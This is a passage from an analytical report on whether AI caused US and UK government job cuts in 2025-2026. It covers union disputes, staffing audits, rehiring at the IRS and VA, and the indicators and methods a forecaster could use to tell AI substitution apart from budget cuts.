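Judge Melissa DuBose had ordered the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to keep its contract with the American Federation of Government Employees. In August 2026 she enforced that order on the eve of a planned cancellation, the department's third attempt (Wagner, 2026, *Judge rejects VA’s third attempt to cancel union contracts*). Another injunction, issued around the start of October, restored union rights at the Bureau of Prisons, but days later at least one prison was still refusing to recognise its union branch (Wagner, 2026, *Bureau of Prisons is the latest agency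 ordered to reinstate union rights*). Unions asked for an injunction at the Defense Department in July.

Other routes look less promising for the unions. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to halt the order at Defense and other agencies, but the Senate removed the measure (Wagner, 2026, *Union renews call for lawmakers to override Trump's anti-union EO*). The Treasury employees' union argues that it cannot get a remedy from the government's own labour authority, and said that the authority's September ruling, which Wagner covered, proved this. Four unions are also fighting new limits on arbitration, according to Law360's *Federal Unions Urge Court To Scrap Arbitration Restrictions*. A federal labour agency used to arrange arbitration whenever a union asked, but now requires the employer's consent.

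Bargaining rights vary by agency and can change within weeks, so they are a poor basis for a forecast several years ahead. Losing these rights would matter most where an agency wants to lay people off quickly. Most of the employees who left in 2025 resigned or retired, and a union contract would have done little to keep them.

### The British strike ballot

The Public and Commercial Services union (PCS) has about 170,000 members in the British civil service, many of them in junior grades. In April 2026 it asked the Cabinet Office to negotiate rules for AI. Its proposal, which Global Government Forum's *UK civil service trade union sets out demands for use of AI* (2026) describes, includes:

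- agreement with unions before a department introduces or redesigns any AI system
- "no job losses, redundancies, or downgrades as a result of AI"
- a clause that lets deployment be paused
- a share of productivity gains as higher pay or shorter hours, possibly a four-day week

The Cabinet Office's reply discussed skills training and time savings but did not mention negotiations. In late August the union was still seeking national talks, according to *The challenge of AI* by its president, Laidlaw (2026).

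By then PCS was heading for a wider dispute. Kaye (2026) reports in *The Re:View 16 October 2026* that it was demanding 10% more pay, a minimum wage of £18 an hour, moves towards a four-day week, no compulsory redundancies and an end to job-cut programmes. The union also wanted an assurance that AI would lead to no job losses. The ballot closed at the start of December. PCS announced that turnout was 50.66% and that 74% of those who voted backed a strike, so about 37% of the members balloted voted for one.

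PCS members had to reach the 50% threshold separately at each employer. They will strike at 86 of the 135 employers, including the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the tax authority, HMRC, which together do much of the country's administrative work. PCS has called on more than 100,000 people to strike on 17 December and plans an overtime ban and other restrictions from the next day.

A small shortfall in turnout can block a strike. Earlier in 2026, 76% of those voting at the Foreign Office backed a strike over job cuts, but turnout was 48.76%, just below the threshold, according to PCS's *News from the NEC* (2026). The union balloted again, and Morning Star's *Miliband urged to stop job cuts as Foreign Office staff begin strike* (2026) reports that staff walked out in July because the department would not rule out compulsory redundancies among up to 2,000 cuts. The union was announcing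 more strike dates in August. A July ballot at the Department for Education also missed the threshold.

A one-day strike has very little effect on the work done. If 100,000 people each miss 7.4 hours, the civil service loses 740,000 hours, or about 490 years of work at 1,500 productive hours a year, which is 0.1% of its annual capacity. The overtime ban could matter more, especially in offices that cut staff before their workload fell and now rely on overtime. British strike mandates now last a year, as Sheffield UCU's *Industrial action ballot result* (2026) notes, so PCS could continue its action for most of 2027.

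### The Department for Business and Trade

The dispute at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) shows how unions respond when an employer gives AI as a reason for cutting posts. In 2025 the department announced that it would cut 1,500 of its 8,000 posts, 600 of them overseas, and the Institute for Government gives the same total. PCS accused it of "gambling on AI" to replace work such as introducing British exporters to foreign buyers.

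Two other unions, Prospect and the FDA (which represents managers and senior officials), asked for a pause in September 2025. They wanted to see the business case, robust analysis behind any efficiency claims for AI, and a slower timetable that would let people leave or transfer (Prospect, 2025). More time would have allowed attrition to account for more of the cuts. At 6% a year with no hiring, attrition would have removed about 750 people between September 2025 and the April 2027 deadline, half the number required. The rest would have to take paid exits or face compulsory redundancy.

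The unions apparently did not win the pause. Newman wrote in *Technology cannot replace trust* (July 2026) that the restructuring would leave a "skeleton staff" of trade advisers in England. Newman, the FDA's officer for the department and a former trade adviser, does not oppose AI but says the department was using it as cover for withdrawing a service. If he is right, the staff reductions are budget cuts rather than substitution by AI.

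The department automated one administrative task during a restructuring and consulted unions about it. Staff had applied for a limited number of posts, and matching them to posts by hand took days. A program now does it in seconds, according to the Digital Trade blog's *Can technology improve people’s experience of organisational change?* (2026). The program follows fixed rules because managers wanted to be able to explain every result. When the team ran it alongside the manual process, it avoided several errors that were made by hand. A human reviewer overrode the program once.

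Outsiders may never be able to tell whether the department met its target, because the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged it with the science and technology department in July 2026. The 6,500 figure therefore no longer corresponds to a separate organisation.

### Does consultation help, or does it protect obsolete posts?

Unions argue that the people who do the work know which steps a machine can take over. Otto and Donaghy (2026) make this case in *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, written for the Fabian Society, a left-leaning think tank, with support from the FDA union. The FDA's general secretary, Dave Penman, says in *Back civil servants to rewire Whitehall, report urges* that members are "not blockers to progress" and complains that departments introduce AI inconsistently.

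The matching program at DBT is a small example of union influence, since early talks with unions and an ethics committee shaped its design. The Social Security pilot in York in the 1980s shows the risk of getting the design wrong, because the new software disrupted a workflow that had suited the office.

Reformers reply that job guarantees preserve posts that are no longer needed. Kaye, of the think tank Re:State, accepts that staff need consultation, training and redeployment, but argues that a blanket guarantee against AI-related job losses would prevent many of the gains. He cites government modelling of £1.1 billion in possible cost reductions and £5.2 billion in productivity improvements, and says savings on that scale plausibly require fewer staff.

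His argument is much stronger against a ban on all AI-related job losses than against a ban on compulsory redundancy. At the average civil service salary, £1.1 billion is about 25,600 posts, or 5% of the service. At a 6% leaving rate, roughly that many people leave in a year, so departments could save the money without dismissing anyone, as long as they could move staff into the posts they still needed to fill.

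Research on private employers suggests that worker representation does little to slow automation. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found that European workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use automation technologies, though this does not show that representation caused it. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth and colleagues, 2021) found that in Germany, where works councils are strong, robots did not raise existing manufacturing workers' risk of losing their jobs. Many moved to other work at the same employer, and the loss of manufacturing jobs fell entirely on young people whom firms no longer hired. The study did not isolate the effect of unions, and factories differ from benefits offices, but if governments cut jobs through attrition, the losses would also fall on young people who would otherwise have been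 hired.

The closest British precedent is the job cuts at DWP in the mid-2000s. The department planned to cut 30,000 posts and move benefit processing from 650 sites to 100. PCS called the plan the "height of naivety", according to Personnel Today's *Union threatens action over naive job cuts at DWP*. Eurofound records that the department still removed the 30,000 posts within three years, without significant numbers of compulsory redundancies. The union's opposition may have helped to keep the departures voluntary.

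### What a forecaster should change

Unions should almost always change a forecast of how staff leave. Where unions are strong, a forecaster should expect attrition, transfers and paid exits, and should include the cost. The National Audit Office expects more than 8,500 British civil servants to leave under current exit schemes by March 2027 at a cost of £536 million, or about £63,000 each. A department that cannot afford such payments has to cut jobs more slowly or force people out.

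How much unions can delay a cut depends on whether it is planned to happen faster than attrition. The Dutch plan needs a fall of only 1.9% a year, so its unions have little to delay overall. However, The Straits Times reports that some ministries and agencies could lose as much as 60% of their staff. If 6% of staff left each year, nine years without any hiring would remove only 43%, so redundancy rights would matter in those places. A delay of up to a year is a reasonable allowance for the part of a cut that exceeds attrition, though this is a judgement based on a few disputes.

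Guarantees can also expire. Sheffield UCU's *Balloting for industrial action* reports that union action at the University of Sheffield ruled out compulsory redundancies until 31 March 2026, and that the branch was soon balloting over new cuts.

Notice periods should add little to the timetable for a case system. Canada's 180-day period can run during the three to eight years it takes to buy and install such a system. But notice periods could noticeably delay a chat assistant that an agency wants to introduce within months.

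The total should change only if a government agrees in writing that AI will not eliminate any jobs, or that unions must approve each system. The British government is unlikely to agree to either while it is cutting administration budgets by 16%, and the chance that it does so by the end of 2027 is probably about one in twenty. Even a signed guarantee would be hard to enforce. A department could leave a post empty and blame its budget, and without figures for hours per case, the union could not prove that AI was the reason.

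## Did AI cause the government job cuts of 2025 and 2026?

Few agencies publish how many staff hours a case takes, so a government can credit AI with job losses it ordered for other reasons, and a department can blame its budget for the loss of posts that AI made unnecessary. The American reduction of 2025 was almost entirely a budget cut. The president ordered it, and agencies looked for AI tools after their staff had left. The British evidence is less clear. Since late 2023, departments have advertised fewer posts in the occupations most exposed to AI, and AI may explain part of that decline.

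### Where the American cuts fell

All 22 agencies in GAO's June 2026 audit had fewer staff in January 2026 than in December 2024, and their combined workforce shrank by nearly 256,000. They hired 127,360 people but lost about three times as many, mostly through retirement, ordinary resignation or the deferred resignation offer. The few layoffs were nearly all at the departments of Education, State, and Health and Human Services. Agencies also dismissed 6,697 people during their probation.

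| Agency | Staff, December 2024 | Staff, January 2026 | Change | Hires per 100 leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4,273 | 2,326 | −45.6% | 10 |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | 13,391 | 8,467 | −36.8% | 4 |
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | 3,037 | 2,006 | −33.9% | 15 |
| Treasury | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26.1% | 13 |
| Social Security Administration (SSA) | 57,952 | 49,988 | −13.7% | 1 |
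| Veterans Affairs | 480,075 | 445,256 | −7.3% | 51 |
| Homeland Security | 231,337 | 229,342 | −0.9% | 92 |
| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% | 34 |

The agencies that process the most claims did not lose the most staff, as they should have if AI had taken over the work. The Social Security Administration, which does little besides process claims, lost only slightly more than the average. The Department of Education, which President Trump has told his officials to wind down, lost almost half its staff. USAID, the foreign aid agency that his administration dismantled, went from 4,895 people to 258. Homeland Security, which enforces the immigration laws, replaced nearly everyone who left, although it also employs thousands of people to process applications.

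The Treasury is the exception. Almost all of its job losses were at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where many of the people who left did administrative work that AI could plausibly do.

### Staff left first

The government made its resignation offer on 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump took office. By the end of June, agencies had approved about 144,000 deferred resignations. GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its purchasing list only in August, so most people who accepted the offer did so before their agencies could easily buy a chat assistant.

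GSA's buildings service cut its staff by 45% without first planning what workforce it would need, according to GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2026). Another agency then had to delay getting rid of unneeded offices because the service had too few cost estimators. Government Executive (2026) reports that the service set no measures for judging whether the overhaul had worked, and that it withdrew nearly 400 layoff notices in September 2025. Managers replacing people with software would first have had to work out which tasks the software could do.

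A separate review by GAO (2026) found that OPM lost 35% of its staff between December 2024 and March 2026. In its 2027 budget request, OPM then proposed AI tools for offices with fewer staff, including its finance office. Its retirement office shrank by 16% between fiscal 2024 and 2026, while a historic surge of federal retirements added to its work. OPM gave the auditors no documents and would not answer their questions about its reasons. Given the budget request, some managers may have expected AI to fill the gaps when they let people go, but there is no sign that hours per case had already fallen.

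Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would at least partly make up for staff losses at the IRS, FedScoop reports. By April 2026 the agency was planning to lose nearly 4,000 more staff, according to Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026). The agency said in its budget request that without modernisation it "would be unable to sustain performance with a reduced headcount".

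The cuts also removed many of the people who would have built AI systems to do the lost staff's work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by May 2025 the IRS research unit had lost 63 people who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff. The chief technology officer's AI team had lost half its people and stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects. The purchasing office had lost over 40% of its staff, and about 80% of the agency's AI uses depended on contractors. One official said the IRS might never use a model that picks tax returns for audit, because it might not have enough staff to do the audits.

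An IT official at the Department of Agriculture thinks the department no longer has enough people to keep a human checking AI's work (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency that stops checking will spend fewer hours on each case, but if errors rise, it has cut quality rather than substituted AI for labour.

### What happened at the tax agency

During 2025 the IRS shrank from roughly 102,000 staff to 74,000, according to AP's *IRS did better than expected after slashing staff, except on the phone*. The Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA) counted 31,273 departures in its *Snapshot Report* (2026), including about 32% of the tax examiners, who process returns. The Taxpayer Services division, which answers the public's questions, lost 11,330 people.

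The IRS soon had to find people for the same work. Between September 2025 and January 2026 it hired 2,287 people into Taxpayer Services, nearly all to answer phones, but 590 of them already worked for the agency. It offered 1,262 people who had taken deferred resignation the chance to return, and 422 came back. In February it moved 1,173 employees from other divisions into Taxpayer Services against their will, at first for 120 days. More than half held senior grades, and they kept their pay while doing work normally done several grades lower. The IRS would hardly have paid senior specialists to do this work if its AI could answer taxpayers' questions.

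Frank Bisignano, who runs both the IRS and SSA, said publicly in March 2026 that he felt good about his staff numbers, although the IRS had asked for and received special authority to hire 8,000 people quickly, according to an internal memo that NOTUS obtained. In April he told Fox Business' *IRS CEO addresses staffing concerns* that his organisations raised productivity through technology. He had told Congress, in the future tense, that AI "will be part of speeding up everything we're doing". OPM's director, Scott Kupor, was more cautious. In WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year*, he promoted recruitment and said AI would not completely replace federal workers.

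The 2026 tax season went better than many people had feared. The IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns and paid more than 90 million refunds, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026). But Erin Collins, the advocate and an independent watchdog within the IRS, said that people who needed help often struggled to get it (Bramwell, 2026, *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*). The agency had missed its target of 3,500 seasonal hires by more than 1,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Three Key Themes as IRS CEO Meets Lawmakers at Tax Season's End*. The inspector general concluded that missed hiring goals had hurt service (Newhouse, 2026, *IRS missed hiring goals for 2026 tax season*).

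The IRS may have processed returns successfully with a quarter fewer staff because it had been unusually large, which is a simpler explanation than AI having replaced them. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general considers the reduced headcount "consistent with historical staffing". If the agency handled earlier tax seasons with about as many people, it did not need AI to get through this one. Some of the work also went undone. The inspector general had warned before the season that backlogs of amended returns and taxpayer letters had grown significantly.

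The best candidate for real substitution is the IRS's automated telephone and chat service. It had about 5 million sessions during the 2024 tax season and nearly 25 million in 2025, before most of the staff had left. The IRS's overall service in 2025 was similar to earlier years, according to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026). But a session may end without an answer, and telephone service was the weak point in 2026, so the bots had evidently not taken over the work of the people who left.

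By October 2026, the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people that year while its headcount stayed about the same (Heckman 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). It must have replaced nearly everyone who left. If AI were steadily reducing the work, the IRS could have shrunk further by leaving those posts empty. But many of the hires were probably seasonal, and the agency still wants to be smaller.

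### Rehiring elsewhere, and Social Security

Government agencies refilled about 20,600 of the posts that people left under deferred resignation, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group. OPM disputed the group's findings and said agencies had not replaced about 85% of these leavers (Newhouse, 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). The two figures are compatible, since 20,600 is 16% of the 129,000 people who left under the offer. Neither figure shows whether the work in the empty posts had disappeared.

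MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds* reports that the replacements were often more junior. If AI had caused the changes, one might expect the opposite, because Claude cut a larger share of junior posts than of middle-grade or senior ones in the British team redesigns described earlier. But this is weak evidence against AI as the cause, because junior staff are cheaper and Kupor wants to recruit more young people.

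SSA replaced almost none of the staff it lost in 2025, so it is a better place than the IRS to look for AI substitution. But the backlogs and waiting times in its budget plan do not show how many staff hours each claim took. Factors besides AI could also have helped SSA cope with fewer people. Disability claims had fallen, and state employees, who are not in the federal count, make most first decisions on them. SSA also planned more overtime, which suggests its managers still needed many of the lost hours.

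### Fewer adverts for exposed jobs in Britain

Most civil servants who leave do so by choice, so job cuts caused by AI would probably show up first as posts that departments do not refill. Ledingham and colleagues looked for this in British job adverts. They defined an occupation as a combination of department, profession and grade, such as executive officers in operational delivery at one ministry. For each of 949 occupations, they calculated the average AI exposure of the jobs advertised between October 2019 and November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. They also counted the posts advertised in each occupation every month until March 2026.

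Their regression adjusts these counts for each occupation's usual level of advertising and for monthly changes common to all occupations. It shows whether advertising for the more exposed occupations fell relative to the less exposed ones after ChatGPT appeared.

Occupations more exposed to AI did advertise fewer posts, but in the first year the relationship was weak and just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0565). In the second year, from November 2023 to October 2024, an occupation one standard deviation (about five percentage points) more exposed advertised 10.4% fewer posts. The typical occupation advertised three posts a month, so the difference is just under four posts a year. The relationship remained significant until the data ended in March 2026.

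The result held when the researchers dropped the largest occupations, excluded small ones, allowed for junior administrative grades behaving differently, and shortened the baseline to avoid the pandemic. Occupations whose tasks varied more in their exposure to AI seemed to advertise slightly more posts, as one would expect if staff moved to the tasks AI cannot do, but that effect was not reliable.

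None of these checks can show that AI was the cause, and the researchers do not claim it was. They have no data on which departments used AI. The government's large Copilot trial began only in October 2024, the last month of the second year, so the 10.4% fall came before the government had given most officials an AI assistant. Some staff were using ChatGPT on their own, and some managers may have left posts empty because they expected AI to help soon. Either could have contributed to the fall, but probably not much that early.

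Hiring controls are a strong rival explanation. Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, announced a cap on civil service numbers in October 2023, a month before the second year began. The regression would remove the effect of a cap that reduced all hiring equally. But if departments protected prison officers and border staff and froze recruitment at headquarters, the result would look like an effect of AI, because desk jobs are presumably more exposed to AI than guarding prisoners. The researchers tested the 2023 and 2024 spring budgets and found no sudden break in either month, but a gradual tightening would not have produced one.

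Exposed occupations may also have been coming down from an earlier hiring boom. The relationship between exposure and job advertising had already begun to shift in the last third of the period before ChatGPT's release, and AI cannot explain that early shift. The researchers' estimate barely changed when they compared later years with only that last third. This makes the problem less serious but doesn't rule out a trend that was already under way.

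The regression also compares occupations with one another and does not measure total hiring. If a department advertised ten fewer analyst posts and ten more inspector posts, AI-exposed work would make up a smaller share of its advertised posts, but the department would stay the same size. The civil service was still growing in 2024 and 2025.

### Why the American exposure study cannot detect AI

In American federal agencies, Pieroni and Rossello Roig found that a one-standard-deviation rise in quarterly exposure was associated with a routine share 1.42 percentage points lower and an expert share about 1.5 points higher. Because of how they built the exposure score, this result cannot show that AI pushed out clerks.

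The exposure measure gives every occupation a fixed score and averages the scores across each agency's staff. Suppose an agency has 400 maintenance workers who score −1 and 600 analysts who score +1, so its average exposure is 0.2. If it contracts out 100 of the maintenance jobs, its average exposure rises to 0.33 and the share of routine staff falls from 40% to 33%. Both changes happen without anyone using AI, and the same contracting out would have produced them in 1990.

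The regression therefore relates one effect of a changing staff mix to another. The researchers show that the part of the change that could come from technology is zero by construction. They also tried a different exposure index, but that doesn't help because its scores are fixed too. Their definition of routine work includes blue-collar jobs, so part of the fall may have nothing to do with paperwork. About two-thirds of the period they studied came before ChatGPT.

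The study is still useful to forecasters because it shows that agencies were already moving from routine to expert staff before language models arrived. A continued shift after 2024 would therefore not by itself be evidence that AI caused it.

### A British department that cited AI

Among the British departments cutting staff, the Department for Business and Trade ran the most careful Copilot evaluation, so it offers the best comparison of a claim about AI with evidence. It planned to remove 1,500 of 8,000 posts. After correcting for wasted effort, its evaluators found that users saved roughly 25 minutes a day, or 5.6% of a working day. If staff in all 8,000 posts had saved that much, and managers had used all the saved time to cut jobs, the department could have done without about 450 posts, or 30% of the planned cut.

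AI's true share of the cuts is probably far smaller. Only 1,000 people had licences in the pilot, and 600 of the posts were overseas, where trade staff spend much of their time meeting people. Newer tools may save more before the cuts finish in April 2027. But departments would have to make savings whether or not AI worked, because their administration budgets are planned to fall.

### How much to credit to AI

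An upper limit for the United States comes from generously assuming that a quarter of the staff in the 22 agencies had an AI assistant throughout 2025, that it saved each of them 26 minutes a day, and that agencies turned all of that time into job cuts. AI would then account for about 33,000 posts, or 13% of the net reduction. In the British welfare department's survey, nine in ten of those who saved time spent it on other tasks. If agencies turned only a tenth of the time into job cuts, AI's share would fall to 3,300 posts, or a little over 1%.

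A figure near 1% is the more believable of the two, but it measures hours that AI may have covered after people left, not whether AI led anyone to order the cuts. It would be too low if some agency had quietly automated whole cases on a large scale, though the rush to hire and reassign staff at the IRS suggests that the IRS had not.

In Britain, an occupation that normally replaces the 6% of its staff who leave each year would shrink by about 0.6% a year if it hired 10.4% fewer people. AI could have contributed at most that much to the gap between two occupations one standard deviation apart, and only if it caused the whole relationship. Few officials had AI tools when the gap opened, so a reasonable guess is that AI contributed less than half of that, or under 0.3% a year. The US Treasury's first computers reduced its staff at about the same rate between 1956 and 1962.

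## Which indicators would show real substitution?

If AI has been removing fewer than 0.3% of posts a year from Britain's more exposed occupations, the loss will not be visible in total headcount. In a department of 5,000 people, that is fewer than 15 posts a year, and one late recruitment round could leave as many empty. Forecasters therefore need leading indicators, which change before total headcount does. The table lists ten, roughly in the order they change. The timings are judgements.

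| Indicator | If AI replaces staff time | If the budget is cut | Where the data come from | When it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money moved from pay to software | Software spending rises, then pay falls | Pay falls alone, or both fall | Budget requests, contract records | A year or more before headcount |
| Share of cases closed without staff action | Rises | Stays flat | Agency statements, audits | At deployment |
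| Staff hours per case at constant accuracy | Falls | Stays flat or rises | Internal time records, seldom public | Within months of deployment |
| Task content of new vacancies | Less processing, more checking | Same duties, fewer adverts | Job adverts | Months before headcount |
| Refill rate by exposure of the post | Falls in exposed posts | Falls in most posts | Personnel files, job adverts | Months before headcount |
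| Overtime | Steady or lower | Rises | Budget tables, agency announcements | Within months of a cut |
| Backlog and waiting time | Steady or lower | Grow | Agency performance tables | Within months of a cut |
| Contractor spending on casework | Steady or lower | Rises | Contract records | Within a year of a cut |
| Rehiring | Rare | Common | Audits, one-off data requests | Six months to a year after a cut |
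| Error and appeal rates | Steady | Rise | Quality reviews, appeals statistics | A year or more after a cut |

Only hours per case measures substitution directly, and the other nine are circumstantial evidence. The calculation has to include every place where an agency could put the missing hours:

**hours per case = (staff hours + overtime + contractors' hours + hours to correct extra errors) ÷ cases decided**

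The last item in the brackets holds accuracy constant. If an agency makes 1,000 more mistakes than before and each takes two hours to correct, the calculation adds 2,000 hours.

### Timing, concentration and quality

Real substitution begins after a system goes live. An agency that loses people in March and buys software in August did not replace them with that software, though the software may later help it manage without them. Job adverts are the quickest public evidence of timing. According to *Postings vs accessions*, an unofficial tracker of federal recruitment, adverts collapsed almost at once in most departments after the hiring freeze of January 2025. New hires fell a few months later, because agencies completed recruitment already under way.

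Substitution should also be concentrated in the posts whose work AI can do, whereas losses from a budget cut follow age and eligibility for a buyout, because the cut removes whoever takes the offer. The GAO audit of June 2026 allows a rough test because it splits hires and departures by type of work. In the second half of 2025 the Department of Agriculture hired about two people for every 100 who left its professional jobs, such as scientists, and about two for every 100 who left its administrative jobs, which in federal usage means analysts and managers. The figure for technical support staff was 16, probably because that group includes seasonal forestry workers. The freeze was nearly as severe for scientists as for analysts, and 84% of the people who left that summer had taken deferred resignation. Both facts fit a budget cut. But the groups are very broad, and Ledingham and colleagues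 found that profession and grade explain little of the variation in exposure, so these figures would not reveal a small AI effect within a group.

The work has to pass the same quality test before and after deployment. Software at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) grants some death benefits to survivors without staff involvement and passes any claim it cannot grant to an official. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 of these decisions, made in the year to August 2024. Besides the legal and procedural faults described earlier, at least 2% of them led to improper payments. VA's own quality checks were poorly suited to finding the legal faults, because reviewers of automated claims mainly checked whether the software had read the data correctly and followed its rules. For claims that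 staff handled, they also checked the summary of evidence and whether the decision was right. The software also decides only claims that are easy to grant. For both reasons, comparing the two error rates could make automation look more accurate than it is.

### Two agencies that each lose a tenth of their staff

Suppose two benefit agencies, Alder and Birch, each employ 1,000 people and decide a million claims a year. In one year 160 people leave each agency and each hires 60, so both shrink to 900. Alder installed a claims system before the posts fell vacant. Birch had its budget cut and bought no such system.

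| Measure | Both, before | Alder, after | Birch, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (FTE) | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Claims received | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Claims decided | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 980,000 |
| Claims closed without staff action | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Claims waiting at year end | 100,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Staff hours, excluding overtime | 1,500,000 | 1,350,000 | 1,350,000 |
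| Overtime hours | 20,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Contractors' hours | 80,000 | 80,000 | 130,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Claims processors replaced | – | 15 of 112 | 42 of 112 |
| Other staff replaced | – | 45 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Spending on software | $2m | $5m | $2m |

Measured by staff hours per claim decided, both agencies become more productive. The figure falls from 1.5 hours to 1.35 at Alder (10%) and to 1.38 at Birch (8%).

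Alder and Birch differ once overtime and contractor hours are counted. Alder's hours per claim fall from 1.6 to 1.44, still a 10% improvement, while Birch's fall only to 1.57. Birch also makes 29,400 more wrong decisions than it would have made at its old error rate. If each takes two hours to correct, Birch's figure rises to 1.63 hours per claim, slightly worse than before the cut. Birch has made up for its lost staff hours with overtime, contractors, a longer queue and more mistakes.

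The refill figures would have raised the suspicion earlier, without any data on hours. Alder replaced 13% of the claims processors who left and 94% of the other staff who left, while Birch replaced 37.5% of both groups.

Alder's figure for staff time per claim could mislead its managers. Because the software takes the simple claims, the 850,000 that staff still handle average 1.69 hours each, up from 1.6. A manager who looked only at those claims would conclude that her staff had slowed down. The calculation has to cover all claims or compare claims of the same type.

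Most real agencies will fall somewhere between Alder and Birch.

### What governments publish

An outsider could fill in only some of the rows in the Alder and Birch table for a real agency.

| Published data | Frequency | What they cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM's federal workforce files | Monthly | Staff, hires and leavers by agency, occupation and age | Contractors, cases, hours per case |
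| British civil service statistics | Quarterly (ONS), annual (Cabinet Office) | Headcount and FTE by department; grade and profession once a year | Contractors, cases, hours per case |
| US agencies' AI inventories | Annual | AI uses and their stage of deployment | Number of cases handled, reliable links between years |
| Audit reports | Irregular | Errors, causes, sometimes refills | Regular repeats of the same measure |
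| Agency performance tables | Weekly to annual | Cases, backlogs, waits, accuracy | Staff hours, often overtime |

The American personnel files are the most useful for spotting a budget cut. OPM's *Data Downloads* (2026) provides them as individual records without names. *OPM Federal Workforce Data Portal*, an unofficial guide to the files, lists 11 age brackets and 511 occupations, so an analyst can check whether losses cluster among people near retirement or in particular jobs. According to OPM's *Release Notes* (2026), each month's data appear about five weeks after the month ends, and OPM has updated its job advert data daily since October 2026.

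Missing records can look like job cuts. When OPM first published the June 2026 data, about 83,000 records from the Department of War were missing, some 4% of the federal workforce. An analyst who compared the May and June figures in August would have seen what looked like a mass layoff. OPM had restored all the records by 7 October. That month it also published new versions of its raw files on staff, hires and leavers back to January 2010, so analysts who depend on the series should keep dated copies.

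Rehiring is harder to track. GAO could not tell how many of the 127,360 people hired in 2025 had previously worked for the same agency. In Britain, the job adverts that Ledingham and colleagues analysed are better evidence for the refill and vacancy indicators than the official statistics, because the adverts describe duties. The National Audit Office has asked for more central support for departments' workforce planning, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (2026).

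The most important missing data is on staff hours per case. An agency could provide most of it by reporting three numbers each year for each type of case: total staff hours, cases decided, and errors found using a checklist that stays the same from year to year.

### Veterans' disability claims

VA's weekly public reports on disability claims show how much an outsider can learn about substitution without data on staff hours. MeriTalk reported that VA's average processing time fell from 141.5 days to 80.7 after January 2025, and that officials credited automation. By May 2026, the backlog of claims pending for more than 125 days had fallen by over 70%, according to The War Horse.

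Hiring and overtime are other explanations. VA hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and they have since gained experience. It also required them to work 25 hours of overtime a month, which adds 14% to an ordinary month's paid hours. In its testimony to Congress, *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, the Veterans of Foreign Wars credited hiring and overtime as well as automation.

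In August 2025, VA said staff were completing claims 17.8% faster than in the previous fiscal year (*VA Processes Record-Breaking Number of Disability Claims This Year*, 2025). Overtime explains less of this gain than it seems to, because the previous year had compulsory overtime too. Most processors had to work up to four extra hours a week until July 2024 (*VA Dropping Mandatory Overtime for Most Claims Processors*, 2024), and the new requirement began only in May 2025. Training and experience are more likely than overtime to be the alternative to automation as an explanation for the 2025 gain. Overtime matters more for 2026, because VA brought it back in December 2025 after pausing it during the shutdown.

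VA's accuracy rate depends on whether it is measured by individual medical issue or by whole claim, and its trend depends on the starting date. VA gets about 94% of issues right but only 84% of whole claims. The two figures are consistent if a typical claim has about three issues, since 0.94³ is about 0.83. By VA's account, accuracy per issue fell from close to 97% in the spring of 2022 to 90% by the end of 2024. The current 94% is therefore an improvement since the present administration took office but a decline since 2022.

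Some of the work may have moved to a later stage. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that pending "higher-level reviews", which veterans request to have a decision looked at again, have doubled since January 2025. VA says that veterans still appeal about 11% of decisions. If so, 18% more decisions would produce only about 18% more appeals, so the doubling must come largely from slower reviews or from veterans choosing this kind of review more often. Either way, VA has more hours of review work outstanding than before. VA employees say the tool that summarises evidence makes mistakes that can lead VA to delay or deny benefits, according to *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026).

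A VA official told Congress in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, FedScoop reported, so the share closed without staff is zero. Any substitution must therefore be in gathering and reading evidence. About 80% of the 600,000 pending claims were at that stage, but much of that time is spent waiting for records and medical examinations, which takes few staff hours. Automation has probably saved VA some staff time, but the public data cannot show how much.

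### Comparing offices that get a system earlier and later

An agency can measure substitution much better than outsiders can, provided it installs a system in stages. It compares the change in hours per case at the offices that have the system with the change over the same months at offices still waiting for it. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences comparison:

**effect = (change in early offices) − (change in later offices)**

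Suppose hours per claim fall from 1.5 to 1.32 in the offices that get the AI system first. Over the same period, they fall from 1.52 to 1.46 in the offices that don't have it yet, because the agency has shortened a form that everyone uses. Subtracting the second drop (0.06 hours) from the first (0.18 hours) shows that the system saved 0.12 hours per claim, or 8%. A simple before-and-after comparison of the early offices would put the saving at 12%.

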